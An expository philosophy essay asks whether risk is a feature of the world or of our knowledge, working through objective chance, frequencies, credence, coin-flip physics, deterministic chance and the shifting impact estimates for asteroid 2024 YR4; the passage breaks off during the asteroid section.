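# Whether risk is a feature of the world or of our knowledge

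## What it means to ask whether risk is in the world

In everyday speech, a risk is the possibility that something unwanted will happen, such as a house fire or a bridge collapse. Since the 1970s the study of risks has grown into a large field that draws on engineering, toxicology, psychology and sociology, but its researchers still disagree about what kind of thing a risk is. Some think it is a feature of the physical world, like the strength of a bridge, while others think people construct it from their beliefs, fears and values.

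In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes a person who comes across a grass snake and does not know whether it is poisonous. Grass snakes have no poison, so there is no risk that it will poison her. This is a fact about the snake, and she is uncertain only because she does not know it. Hansson thinks the relation between risk and uncertainty is partly like the relation between truth and belief.

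One paragraph earlier in the same entry, however, he writes that where there is a risk, something must be unknown or have an unknown outcome. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, illustrates this with a factory. If we know whether the factory will explode, we have no reason to call the explosion a risk. We speak of a risk of explosion when we do not know whether it will happen.

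The two remarks are logically consistent, since ignorance could be necessary for risk without being sufficient. But they are harder to reconcile once we ask whose ignorance counts. Suppose a saboteur has hidden a time bomb in the factory. She knows it will go off at noon, and the workers know nothing about it. If we reason as Hansson does about the snake, whether there is a risk depends only on the facts, not on anyone's state of mind. If we reason as he does about the factory, the workers can speak of a risk of explosion but the saboteur cannot.

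The reasoning in the snake example may rule out too many risks. The snake poses no risk because a fact about its body rules out the harm. But if a bridge stands through tonight's storm, that will presumably be because of facts about its steel and the wind. If such facts always cancel a risk, then nobody has ever run a risk and come through unharmed, which is absurd. So anyone who speaks of a risk has to hold some facts fixed, such as the anatomy of the species, and let others vary, such as the strength of the next gust. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, makes this a general requirement: a claim that some event is possible is incomplete until one says what one is treating as constant, such as the laws of nature or the structure of society, and what as variable. This leaves open whether the division between fixed and variable facts is a feature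 of the world or a choice people make.

Hansson's two remarks are easy to reconcile in one kind of case, where the future is open. An outcome can be unknown because nobody has looked, or because there is not yet anything to find out. If the future is open, everybody is ignorant for the second reason, which is a fact about the world. It is far from obvious that outcomes involving bridges and factories are open in this way.

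### Five meanings of the word

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "risk". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common meanings and illustrates each with an example about smoking.

| Meaning of "risk" | Example | Is it a quantity? |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted event that may or may not occur | Lung cancer is a major risk for smokers | No |
| The cause of such an event | Smoking is a major health risk | No |
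| The probability of such an event | The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50% | Yes, a number from 0 to 1 |
| The statistical expectation value of such events | The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have examined | Yes, in deaths or some other unit of harm |
| The fact that someone decides with known probabilities | Whether to smoke is a "decision under risk", because the probabilities of the diseases are so well known | No, though it presupposes known quantities |

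To calculate the expectation value, an analyst multiplies the probability of each unwanted event by a measure of its severity and adds up the results. If 200 divers carry out an operation in which each has a 0.1% probability of dying, the expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If another operation has a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of a different accident that kills one, the expected number is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. These figures are averages over many imagined repetitions, and they are useful because analysts can add and compare them. An American study of reactor safety introduced the expectation value into risk analysis under the name "risk" in 1975, and many disciplines now treat it as the standard technical meaning of the word.

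Because "risk" has five meanings, two people can easily disagree about whether it is in the world when they are talking about different things. Almost anyone would agree that a tumour or a cigarette is in the world. In a University of Stavanger podcast (2025), the risk scientist Terje Aven observes that if risk is defined as an event, as the sociologist Eugene Rosa defined it, then it is not a social construction. (A thing is socially constructed if its existence, or only the concept people use to pick it out, depends on social practice.) Aven does regard the result of a risk assessment as a social construction, because it depends partly on an analyst's judgment. The phrase "decision under risk" describes what the decision-maker knows, so risk in that sense depends on somebody's knowledge.

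It helps to use "risk" only for the possibility of an unwanted event, "probability" or "expected harm" for a number, and "hazard" for a thing or condition that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has noticed it. However, "probability" is itself no clearer than "risk" was before its meaning was narrowed.

### One die, four probabilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: a physical concept that applies to systems in the world regardless of what anyone thinks, a person's degree of confidence, and the support that evidence gives to a claim. It helps to separate chances from frequencies within the physical concept, because risk analysts usually have only frequencies to work with. A die can illustrate all four concepts if we imagine a player who loses her house if it lands on one.

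Objective chance is a probability that belongs to a physical set-up, here the die and the way the croupier throws it, and does not depend on what anyone believes. With a fair die, the chance of a one is 1/6. If somebody has secretly weighted the die, the chance is different, even if everyone at the table believes the die is fair.

A frequency is found by counting. If the die lands on one 112 times in 600 throws, the frequency of ones is 112/600, or about 0.19. This figure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion either, but it is not the chance of a one. A fair die can easily produce such a run, and another 600 throws would probably give a slightly different number. The frequency also describes the whole run, and applying it to the single throw on which the house depends takes a further step.

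Credence is how confident a particular person is that something is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A player who has had a bad week may have a credence of 1/2 that the next throw of a die will be a one. We could find out her credence by offering her bets, but it is a fact about her, not about the die.

Evidential probability is how strongly a given body of evidence supports a claim, whatever confidence anyone has in it. Imagine that the die has landed under a cup, and that the croupier peeks and truthfully announces an odd number. The probability of a one given an odd number is the probability of both together divided by the probability of an odd number:

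P(one | odd) = P(one and odd) / P(odd) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

If the gloomy player keeps her credence at 1/2, she is more confident than her evidence warrants. The croupier, who has seen the face of the die, has evidence that supports a one either completely or not at all.

Once the die has stopped moving, whether there is a risk that she has lost her house depends on what "risk" means. Someone who means objective chance should say there is no risk left, since she has already either lost the house or kept it, while someone who means evidential probability should say there is a risk, with a probability of 1/3 on her evidence. Neither is mistaken about the die. They differ in the same way as Hansson's two remarks do, and inspecting the table further would not resolve their disagreement.

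Evidential probability is hard to classify as either objective or subjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a criminal investigation, in which there may be a fact about how strongly the evidence points to each suspect. Such a fact would not be a matter of logic or physics, and it would not depend on what anyone thinks. Some philosophers doubt that such facts exist. In 1926 Frank Ramsey, an early champion of the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, objected to John Maynard Keynes's theory of logical probability that he could not perceive the relations Keynes described, and that other people disagreed about them. If that objection also applies to evidence in general, then a stated probability for an event with no frequency and no chance can only express someone's confidence.

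Accepting one of these concepts does not require rejecting the others. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, counts himself among the subjectivists, for whom probability measures reasonable partial belief, but adds that they "need not make war against other conceptions of probability". Bacciagaluppi (2020), in *Unscrambling Subjective and Epistemic Probabilities*, separates two distinctions that writers often merge. Whether a probability is subjective or objective concerns what it is, he suggests, while whether it is epistemic or ontic depends on whether it is about a state of knowledge or a state of the world. A risk estimate may therefore be somebody's degree of belief and still be about the world.

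### Outcome, probability and harm

The question "Is the risk real?" contains three separate questions. Is the harmful outcome a fact independent of belief? Is its probability also such a fact? And does the outcome count as a harm regardless of what anyone believes? Someone may answer yes to one and no to another, and arguments about risk often shift between them.

The question about outcomes is the easiest. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the thousand people exposed to it who would not otherwise have got it. Chemical A causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets without exposure, so doctors can identify the victims. Chemical B raises the number of leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen. Statisticians can detect the increase, but no one can tell which patients got ill because of the chemical. Chemical C does as much harm as A, but it raises the number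 of lung cancers from 100 to 105, an increase too small to distinguish from random variation.

The numbers here are stipulated, and in practice one would need some theory before believing in an effect like C's. But theory can give good reasons to believe in an effect that can't be detected. If someone pours a little hot water into a lake, no thermometer will register the difference, but elementary physics guarantees that the lake is warmer. Hansson uses this example against a 1996 position statement from the Health Physics Society, a body of radiation-protection specialists. The statement advised against estimating risks numerically below certain doses of radiation and stressed that nobody could detect an effect there. Hansson replies that, as a rule of thumb, epidemiological studies reliably detect only increases of about a tenth or more over the usual rate of a disease. If a disease kills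 about one person in ten, an extra death for every hundred people exposed might go unnoticed.

Probability is harder, and most of the serious opposition to "objective risk" starts there. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, accept that dangers are real but hold that "there is no such thing as 'real risk' or 'objective risk.'" In their view, people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger and uncertainty. In one of their examples, accidental deaths per ton of coal mined in the United States fell substantially between 1950 and 1970, while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. Whether mining became safer depends on which measure is used. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may prefer deaths per ton, while a union leader may prefer deaths per employee.

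This is a weak argument against objective risk, because both figures are frequencies that anyone with the records could check. The example does show that "how risky is coal mining?" has no single answer until somebody chooses a denominator. Once they have chosen one, the facts determine the figure. Gottschalk-Mazouz makes the same observation about travel, where flying may be riskier than driving per hour but less risky per kilometre, and he does not conclude that either comparison is subjective.

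Kunreuther and Slovic have a stronger case with the nuclear engineer's estimate of the probability of a reactor accident, which rests on a theoretical model whose structure and inputs both require judgment. The use of judgment doesn't by itself rule out an objective quantity, since a surveyor also uses judgment and the mountain still has a height. But the comparison assumes that the engineer, like the surveyor, has a quantity to estimate. Hansson points out that severe reactor accidents have been too few to determine their probability from the record, and that most types of reactor in use when he wrote had never had one. If there is no usable frequency, a defender of objective risk must say what the engineer's figure estimates. It could be an objective chance or an evidential probability, but if there is neither, the comparison with the mountain fails.

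Calling an outcome a "risk" implies that it would be harmful. A tourist who hopes for a sunny week speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of it. They can agree on the forecast and on what rain is, but they want different weather, so meteorological facts alone can't establish that rain would be bad.

The valuation need not be arbitrary. Hardly anyone disputes that lung cancer is bad for the person who has it. Gottschalk-Mazouz notes that once people have settled on a standard of value, such as lives lost or the cost of repairs, how much damage an event would do by that standard can be an objective matter. Values also enter, less visibly, when analysts add harms together. A 1 in 1,000 probability that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 probability that ten people die both come to one expected death. Treating them as equally serious is a moral position,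 and Hansson notes that advocates of precaution reject it because they give more weight to preventing large, improbable accidents.

### Hansson's thesis and the cases that test it

*Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* (Hansson 2010) describes the opposition between two views of risk as perhaps the most fundamental divide in risk research. On one view, risk is objectively given and determined by physical facts. On the other, it is a social construction independent of physical facts. Hansson rejects both views, arguing that each tries to simplify a complex concept by discarding part of it. He argues that risk involves both facts and values and has both objective and subjective components, so the task is to identify the components of statements about risk and find out how they combine.

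The case against the two views, as he states them, is strong. Villagers cannot make a grass snake venomous by agreeing that it is, so risk cannot be independent of physical facts. The farmer and the tourist are a problem for the other view, because physical facts alone do not make rain a risk.

Actual opponents hold views that are harder to refute. A risk analyst gives up very little by saying that she counts only deaths, uses only frequencies, and leaves others to decide how bad the deaths are and whether to accept them. On the constructivist side, Kunreuther and Slovic grant that dangers are real, so they do not claim that risk is independent of physical facts. They could accept everything Hansson says about the snake and add that it concerns danger rather than risk. Some of this dispute is therefore over which word to use. Ordinary usage seems to favour Hansson, since most people would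 say that a harmless snake poses no risk. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of “Objective Risk”*, similarly holds that we can describe every risk in several ways, and that value judgments and emotions come into it, but that this is no reason to give up the ideal of objectivity.

The thesis that risk has components of every kind is too easy to agree with, and it is not very informative until one can say which component would make a particular statement of risk true or false. Five cases help to identify that component. A radioactive atom is the objectivist's best case, because physicists attribute the probability of decay to the atom itself. An asteroid's course is settled, so the published odds of an impact seem to describe what astronomers know. A patient who belongs to several groups with different rates of disease has several frequencies and no obvious way to choose between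 them. Asbestos in a wall can be dangerous before anybody has attached a number to it, which suggests that probability may not be essential to risk. A railway plan shows how much risk depends on what people value.

Other cases make it less clear that there are risks to be right or wrong about. One theorist of insurance has claimed that there is no risk in reality. Scientists have feared catastrophes that turned out to be impossible, and the reasoning about the grass snake implies that there was never any risk of them, even if the fear was sensible at the time. There is no series of past catastrophes from artificial intelligence to count, and people who give a probability of one need to say whether they are reporting a chance, a body of evidence or their own confidence.

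## A radioactive atom and a tossed coin: risk as objective chance

Suppose a woman is locked in a room with a single radioactive atom. If the atom decays within the next hour, a detector will open a valve, releasing chlorine gas that will injure her. Erwin Schrödinger described a similar apparatus in 1935, with a cat in place of the woman.

How likely the injury is depends on the atom's half-life, the time within which an atom of that kind has an even chance of decaying. If the half-life is T, the chance of decay within a time t is

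P(decay within t) = 1 − 2^(−t/T).

An atom with a half-life of one hour has a 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 chance of decaying within the hour. If the half-life is ten hours, the chance is 1 − 2^(−0.1), or about 0.067, so the gas would escape in roughly one such room in fifteen.

This formula includes only the kind of atom and the length of time, not what the woman believes or what anyone else knows. Unlike a machine or a person, the atom doesn't age, so if an atom with a half-life of ten hours has already lasted a week, its chance of decaying in the next hour is still 0.067.

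Quantum mechanics explains where such numbers come from. In one common type of decay, a particle escapes from the nucleus although it lacks the energy to get over the barrier that holds it in. In 1928 George Gamow, and independently Ronald Gurney and Edward Condon, showed that the particle's wave function, the mathematical object that represents its state, extends through the barrier, so the particle has some probability of being found outside. On the standard interpretation, the wave function is a complete description of the physical state. Two atoms with the same wave function are therefore physically identical, yet one may decay after ten minutes and the other after a week. Someone who doesn't know whether a snake is poisonous can find out by examining it, but a physicist who knew everything about the atom would still give it a probability of 1/2 of decaying within its half-life. If this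 interpretation is right, nothing yet determines when the atom will decay, so her uncertainty isn't due to a gap in her knowledge.

Some interpretations of quantum mechanics deny this. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, particles always have exact positions, and the time of the decay depends on the particle's starting position. The theory also implies that nobody can know that position precisely enough to predict the decay. In the many-worlds interpretation, which goes back to Hugh Everett in 1957, the atom both decays and survives, in different branches of reality, and the woman is injured in some and unhurt in others. Its defenders disagree about what the figure of 1/2 measures. Both theories are deterministic and designed to reproduce the standard predictions, so nobody can refute them by counting decays. The best case for risk as a feature of the world therefore depends on an unsettled question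 about how to interpret quantum mechanics.

Chances of this kind can matter to people, since the detector and valve in the woman's room turn a single decay into an injury. Something similar can happen without any apparatus, when radiation from one atom damages the DNA of a cell that later grows into a tumour. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reports that the legal philosopher Stephen Perry tends to assume that indeterminism among subatomic particles does not lead to indeterminism in large-scale events. This may be true of bricks and bridges, where the behaviour of countless particles averages out, but it isn't true in these two cases.

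### What a chance might be

Hirvelä (2024) observes that writers on risk generally take risks to be unwanted events with some chance of occurring, and then asks what this notion of chance is. We can use the half-life formula to calculate the chance that an atom will decay, but the formula doesn't settle what kind of fact that chance is.

Karl Popper proposed in the 1950s that a chance is a propensity, a tendency of a physical set-up to produce a certain outcome. The atom has a tendency of strength 1/2 to decay within the hour, much as a glass has a tendency to break when someone drops it. This account works well for single events, because the atom would have this tendency even if it were the only one of its kind.

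However, propensities don't seem to behave like probabilities, as Paul Humphreys argued in 1985. Suppose the detector is unreliable. It opens the valve in 90% of the hours in which the atom decays, and by mistake in 5% of the hours in which it doesn't. With a half-life of one hour, the probability that the atom decayed, given that gas escaped, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

This is a valid probability, but it can't be a tendency of the gas to cause the decay, because the decay happened earlier. A defender of propensities can reply that only some probabilities are propensities, but she then has to explain why a tendency should obey the mathematics of probability at all.

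Frequency theorists avoid mysterious tendencies by identifying the chance with a proportion. On their view, a chance of 1/2 means that half of all such atoms decay within an hour. Many people who work on risk find this more natural. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk, "objective risk" in the risk sciences refers to a frequentist reading of probability, and Gottschalk-Mazouz finds the idea of an objective probability for a single event "rather unintuitive".

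A frequency can differ from what everyone would regard as the chance. Physicists have made only a handful of atoms of oganesson, the heaviest known element. If they had made exactly five, the proportion that decayed within a given time could only be 0, 1/5, 2/5 and so on, but the half-life formula also gives chances in between. Some frequency theorists appeal instead to the proportion in an endless series of imaginary atoms. But nobody has observed that series, and the natural reason for expecting half of those atoms to decay within one half-life is that each has a 1/2 chance of doing so.

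David Lewis's best-system theory bases chances on actual events without equating each chance with a separately counted frequency. Theories that summarise the complete record of everything that ever happens tend to become less simple as they become more informative. The best system is the one that best balances simplicity, informativeness and fit with the record, and the chances are whatever probabilities it contains. For oganesson, the best system would presumably rely on a general theory of nuclei, which draws on the behaviour of far more than five atoms.

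But Lewis's account depends on standards for what counts as simple and how much simplicity a gain in information is worth. If these standards are ours, the chance of decay seems to depend partly on us. Lewis saw the problem and hoped that one system would be far better than its rivals under any reasonable standards. That is plausible for radioactive decay, where one short formula covers an enormous number of events, but less so for wars or stock-market crashes, where rival summaries might do about equally well.

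In *On individual risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes "groupist" from "individualist" understandings of probability, and surveys ways of getting from the group to the individual and back. He concludes that individual risk remains a subtle and elusive concept. The step from group to individual looks easy with atoms because all atoms of an isotope in the same state are alike, whereas people in the same risk group differ.

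### How chances should guide belief

Whatever chances are, they ought to matter to what people believe. If the woman knows that the atom has a chance of 1/2 of decaying and nothing else of relevance, it would be unreasonable for her to be 90% confident of escaping unhurt. Lewis stated this connection as the Principal Principle:

Cr(A | the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

Here Cr is a reasonable person's credence before she considers any evidence, A is an outcome such as the decay, and E is any admissible evidence.

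Evidence is admissible if it bears on whether A happens only by bearing on A's chance. A table of half-lives and a record of how many similar atoms decayed yesterday are both admissible. Once the woman knows that the chance is 1/2, neither should change her credence. A trustworthy message from the future saying the atom will decay would be inadmissible, because it bears on the outcome directly. For the same reason, the smell of chlorine at one o'clock is inadmissible relative to the noon chance of 1/2. But chances change with time, and by one o'clock the chance that the atom has decayed is 0 or 1. If she has smelled and seen nothing, a probability in between can rest only on her evidence, as it does for a die under a cup.

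The principle also applies when nobody knows the chance. Suppose the label has come off the atom's container, and the woman thinks it equally likely that the half-life is one hour or ten. Her credence that the atom will decay within the hour should be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.067 ≈ 0.28.

She knows the chance is either 0.5 or 0.067, but her credence of 0.28 is still reasonable. A risk analyst with the same evidence would report the same figure. So even where objective chances exist, a well-made estimate of risk need not equal any of them.

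Lewis used the principle as a test. He argued that nobody should call a feature of the world "chance" before showing that knowledge of it could constrain what a reasonable person believes. Propensity theorists struggle to meet this test, since it isn't obvious why a tendency of a certain strength should require a matching degree of confidence in the outcome.

The best-system theory has its own problem, a conflict with the Principal Principle. On this theory, an isotope's half-life depends on the whole record of events, including future ones. There is a minute chance that all the isotope's remaining atoms will last for a thousand years. If they did, the best system would contain a longer half-life, and the present chance of decay would be lower than we took it to be. So if the chance of decay is 1/2, this future cannot happen, and a reasonable person should have no credence in it. But under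 the Principal Principle, her credence should equal its minute chance. Lewis revised the principle in 1994 to remove the contradiction. The revised version yields almost exactly the same credences for ordinary purposes, so the problem matters more for the theory's foundations than for estimating risks.

### The physics of a coin

The same setup can use a coin instead of the atom. Someone outside the room flips and catches the coin, and the valve opens if it lands heads. Most people would put the woman's risk of injury at 1/2, as with the one-hour atom. But physicists don't think anything about the coin is undetermined.

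Suppose the coin leaves the thumb at 2.45 metres per second and lands in the hand at the height from which it started. It spends 2 × 2.45 / 9.8 = 0.5 seconds in the air. If it turns over 38 times a second, it makes 19 full turns and lands with the same side up as at the start, but if it turns over 39 times a second, it makes 19 and a half and lands on the other side. A change of less than 3% in the spin reverses the result, and no one's thumb is that precise. But Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery, who published a detailed study of coin flipping in 2007, had a machine precise enough to make a coin land on the side it started on every time.

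A coin flipped by hand usually wobbles, meaning that the axis it turns around changes direction during the flight. The wobble makes the side that started up face upwards for more than half of the flight. If the wobble is large enough, the coin only appears to turn over, and the same side stays up throughout. Diaconis and his colleagues used high-speed recordings of ordinary flips to predict that a coin would land on its starting side about 51% of the time.

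An effect this small takes very many flips to detect. In an earlier attempt, two people made 20,000 flips each, and the results were ambiguous. One got the starting side 10,231 times and the other only 10,014 times. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, therefore had 48 people flip coins of 44 kinds, some of them at "coin flipping marathons" lasting up to twelve hours. Each person flipped in sequences of about 100. They chose the first starting side at random, caught the coin in the hand, and started the next flip from the side that had landed up. They filmed the sequences so that others could check the records.

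The coins landed on their starting side in 178,079 of 350,757 flips, or 50.8%. They landed heads 50.0% of the time, so they showed no bias toward either face. Results varied a good deal between flippers. One got the starting side in 48.7% of 1,600 flips, which is within the range expected without a same-side bias, and another got it in 60.1% of 2,800. The same-side bias weakened as people flipped more coins, perhaps because they learned to flip with less wobble.

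Almost all the flippers were authors of the paper and knew what the model predicted. The films guard against recording errors, but they can't rule out that someone who expected a bias flipped with more wobble. Still, the average was very close to a prediction derived from physics sixteen years earlier, and it would be hard for 48 people to produce an average of 50.8% on purpose.

Hansson observes that the only clear-cut examples of known probabilities are idealised ones, such as dice and coins that we assume to be fair. The experiment supports him, because people had the probability slightly wrong even for the textbook coin. If people in general flip as these 48 did, about fifteen more women in every thousand will be injured when the coin starts heads up than when it starts tails up, and that would have been just as true before anyone measured it.

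### Chance in a deterministic world

These figures are frequencies, and they depend on how much of the situation one describes. The frequency of heads is 50% for coins in general, 50.8% for coins that start heads up, and perhaps 60% for a certain person's flips. Choosing a description is a general problem when applying group figures to single cases, but determinism adds a special difficulty. A complete description of the launch leaves only one possible result, so arguably the real chance of heads was 0 or 1 all along.

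Jonathan Schaffer makes that case in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007). He argues that nothing in a deterministic world could play the role we expect chance to play, including its role in the Principal Principle. Suppose a tossed coin will land heads, and let E be a complete description of the launch together with the laws of motion. E is about the past and the laws, so it would normally count as admissible evidence. If the chance of heads were 1/2, the principle would then require a credence of 1/2 in heads given E. But E logically implies heads, so anyone who knew E should be certain of heads. The chance therefore cannot be 1/2. Schaffer also points out that an outcome with a chance above zero should be possible given the same past and laws, but in a deterministic world only the actual outcome is. Lewis had also denied that chances strictly between 0 and 1 are compatible with determinism.

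Perry uses a similar thought to argue that exposing someone to a risk does not in itself harm them. As Steigleder reports the argument, suppose that about a quarter of the men exposed to a toxin at work fall ill. In a deterministic world, it is already settled which men will fall ill, namely those whose bodies have the characteristics that let the toxin cause the disease. The 25% figure is an objective fact about the group. But for each worker, the risk adds nothing to the fact that he will or won't get ill, and we speak of his risk only because we don't know which.

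Several philosophers have tried to show that a deterministic world can contain chances. Barry Loewer, in *Determinism and Chance* (2001), applies Lewis's own best-system theory. Deterministic laws determine what follows from an exact arrangement of particles, but on their own they don't imply that ice melts in warm water or that about half of all flipped coins land heads. Adding a probability distribution over the possible arrangements of particles in the early universe makes the system far more informative and only slightly more complicated. The best system would therefore contain that distribution and the chances that follow from it.

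In *The Third Way on Objective Probability* (2007), Carl Hoefer locates chances in stable patterns among events, such as the results of roulette wheels and coin flips. These patterns would exist whatever the deepest laws turned out to be, and he doesn't think chances have to come from fundamental physics. In *Deterministic Chance* (2010), Luke Glynn argues that chances are relative to a level of description. He sees no contradiction if the laws of genetics give a child a chance between 0 and 1 of inheriting a gene while the laws governing its parents' particles give a chance of 0 or 1.

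All three need an answer to Schaffer's argument from the Principal Principle, and the obvious one is to deny that a complete description of the launch is admissible. We would learn from it how the coin will land, but nothing new about its chance at the level of coins and thumbs, so it resembles the message from the future. This answer is consistent, but if we can exclude any evidence that would settle the outcome, we could assign a "chance" to anything of which we are ignorant in the same way. Defenders of deterministic chance need a reason for excluding the exact spin of the coin that doesn't also exclude, say, the anatomy of the grass snake.

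Part of this dispute is about who may use the word "chance", since the two sides agree about the physics and about how often coins land heads. The remaining question is whether something about the coin makes 1/2 the right credence for all of us, or whether the figure only describes our ignorance.

Wayne Myrvold argues in *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021) that some probabilities depend partly on the world and partly on our knowledge. He calls them "epistemic chances". Suppose two people agree that a coin will spend half a second in the air, spinning between 30 and 50 times a second without any wobble. Ann thinks all these speeds are equally likely. Ben thinks faster spins are more likely, and his confidence rises steadily from zero at 30 turns a second to its highest point at 50. As the speed increases, the results alternate in narrow bands. The coin lands on its starting side at speeds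 within half a turn per second of 38, on the other side at speeds within half a turn per second of 39, and so on. Ann's credence is spread evenly over the bands, so exactly half of it falls on each result. Ben's credence differs so little between neighbouring bands that half of it falls on each result too.

The coin's dynamics therefore lead two people with different opinions about the launch to the same credence about the landing. If the coin also wobbles, the bands for the starting side become slightly wider, and people with widely varying opinions about the spin will agree that the probability of landing on that side is slightly above 1/2. They can be wrong about that figure, as nearly everyone was before the work of Diaconis and his colleagues.

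But the figure depends on more than physics. Someone whose high-speed camera measured the spin at 38.1 turns a second should be certain that the coin will land on its starting side. Myrvold's method also needs some restriction on what people may reasonably believe. Someone who put all her credence on the bands that produce heads would not end up at 1/2. We would have to call her opinion about the launch unreasonable, but the laws of motion don't make it unreasonable. Myrvold accepts that epistemic chances combine physics with limits on what anyone in our position can know.

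This position also explains why it is wrong to treat the snake like the coin. Small changes in how the coin is launched change the result, so people's initial opinions cancel out. Initial opinions about the snake don't cancel out, so someone who first suspects that it is poisonous will keep suspecting it until she learns some zoology. If Bohm's theory is correct, the atom is like the coin. Its decay depends on its exact starting position, and the main difference is that no camera could reveal that position.

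### Running a risk without knowing it

If there are objective chances, people can face them without knowing it. The woman in the room may be asleep, or may think the detector is a smoke alarm. The chance of decay is the same as if she knew about it, and it is natural to say she is at risk.

In *Risk: A Philosophical Introduction to the Theory of Risk Evaluation and Management* (1983), the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished taking a risk from running one. As Valverde explains in *The Cognitive Status of Risk* (1991), an agent takes a risk when she mindfully chooses a course of action, and runs a risk when the risk exists, whether or not she knows about it. The woman takes a risk if she reads a description of the apparatus and walks in anyway, but only runs one if someone locks her in while she is asleep. An unrecognised risk is therefore still a risk on Rescher's account,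 although nobody can take it in his sense.

This means that a risk exists whether or not the person who runs it knows about it. It doesn't follow that the risk is independent of everyone's knowledge, because whoever built the apparatus may know all about it. The miners of the Ore Mountains, between Saxony and Bohemia, are a stronger example. They breathed radioactive radon gas for centuries before Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896. They knew that mining made men ill, but nobody then knew that decaying atoms were part of the reason.

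Valverde mentions Rescher's distinction while criticising the philosopher Paul Thompson, who defined "real risk" as the combination of chance and negative consequence that exists in the world. Thompson contrasted it with "observed risk", which analysts measure with a theoretical model, and "perceived risk", which people estimate without one. He spoke of real risk partly to make sense of risks that people are unaware of, and perhaps could not have been aware of. Valverde objects that the idea of real risk implies that there are exact values analysts should strive for, and so that certain knowledge is possible. He asks how anyone could tell when an observed risk matches the real one.

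The atom shows that Valverde's objection goes too far. A half-life has a value, but physicists can only estimate it by counting decays, with a margin of error, so a quantity can exist without anyone being able to know it exactly. Valverde also ties belief in exact values of risk to determinism, but the atom has an exact chance of decaying on precisely those interpretations of quantum mechanics that reject determinism. His question about how to compare an estimate with the truth is a better one when there is nothing to count, as with a type of reactor that has never had an accident. In any case, Thompson was an unlikely defender of real risk, since he argued in his reply that anchoring judgments of risk in probability did not go far enough in rejecting the prevailing idea of risk.

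A historical example suggests that running a risk doesn't require a chance strictly between 0 and 1. Rescher (1993), in *Luck and the Enigmas of Fate*, begins with the American bomber that set out on 9 August 1945 to drop an atomic bomb on the Japanese city of Kokura. Cloud and smoke hid the target, and the crew flew on to Nagasaki. Rescher's subject is luck, but the people of Kokura also seem clearly to have run a terrible risk without knowing it. If the weather that morning was already determined, Schaffer's argument implies that the chance of the bomb falling on Kokura was zero. Few people would conclude that the city had been safe. Either a deterministic world contains chances of the kind that Loewer, Hoefer and Glynn defend, or people can run a risk of something that has no chance of happening.

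Rescher (2021) returned to the subject almost forty years later in *Risk Theory*. He accepts that we can measure several things about a chancy situation, including its possible outcomes, the overall expectation, the threat and even luck. But he argues that risk has several components and no single measure, and that people have to assess it by judgment, with close attention to the context.

Suppose a woman is in a room where an atom with a half-life of ten hours controls a lethal gas, so her chance of dying within the hour is 0.067. In a second room, an atom with a half-life of one hour controls a gas that causes a week of illness, so her chance of illness there would be 1/2. We can learn the chances from physics and the effects of the gases from medicine, but not which room is riskier. We could compare the expected harms, but someone has to decide how much worse death is than a week of illness.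 Even then, the expected harm would be the same whether she had volunteered or been locked in, and some people think this difference affects how great a risk is.

Thompson and Dean (1996), in *Competing Conceptions of Risk*, describe a range of views about the place of probability in risk. At one extreme, probability is the essence of risk, and features such as whether people accept it voluntarily are as incidental as the colour of an eye is to its being an eye. At the other, probability is just one feature among many, and risk is like the concept of a game: games can have rules, opponents and time limits, but no one feature is common to them all. The later Rescher's claim that risk has many components moves him away from the first extreme but not all the way to the second, because a thing can have several components and still need every one of them. He denies that a chance is enough to tell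 us how great a risk is, which is compatible with holding that there is no risk without a chance.

The later book is also consistent with the idea that people can run risks without knowing it, since its claim is about how to measure a risk, not whether one exists. Health is similar. Doctors have no single number for it and must weigh blood pressure against eyesight and mood, but a man can be seriously ill without anyone noticing. Rescher's general philosophy would allow for both claims. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he holds that our minds do not create real things, although how we conceive of them depends on our minds. Applied to the woman's room, this would mean that the atom's chance of decaying is there to be discovered, while people group that chance and an injury together under the heading of "risk".

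## Asteroid 2024 YR4: risk when the outcome is already settled

On 27 December 2024 an automated telescope in Río Hurtado, Chile, discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4, which had passed Earth two days earlier. It orbits the Sun about once every four years, so it would be back near Earth in December 2028 and December 2032. Groups at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and NEODyS in Italy routinely calculate whether asteroids might hit Earth, and all three found that this one might do so on 22 December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA (Borzych, 2025), puts the first estimate of the probability at about 0.05%.

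Estimates of impact probability usually fall as more observations come in, but this one kept rising. It passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first non-exercise warning of a possible impact. On 18 February NASA's figure reached 3.1%, the highest it had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that it had fallen to 0.004% by 24 February.

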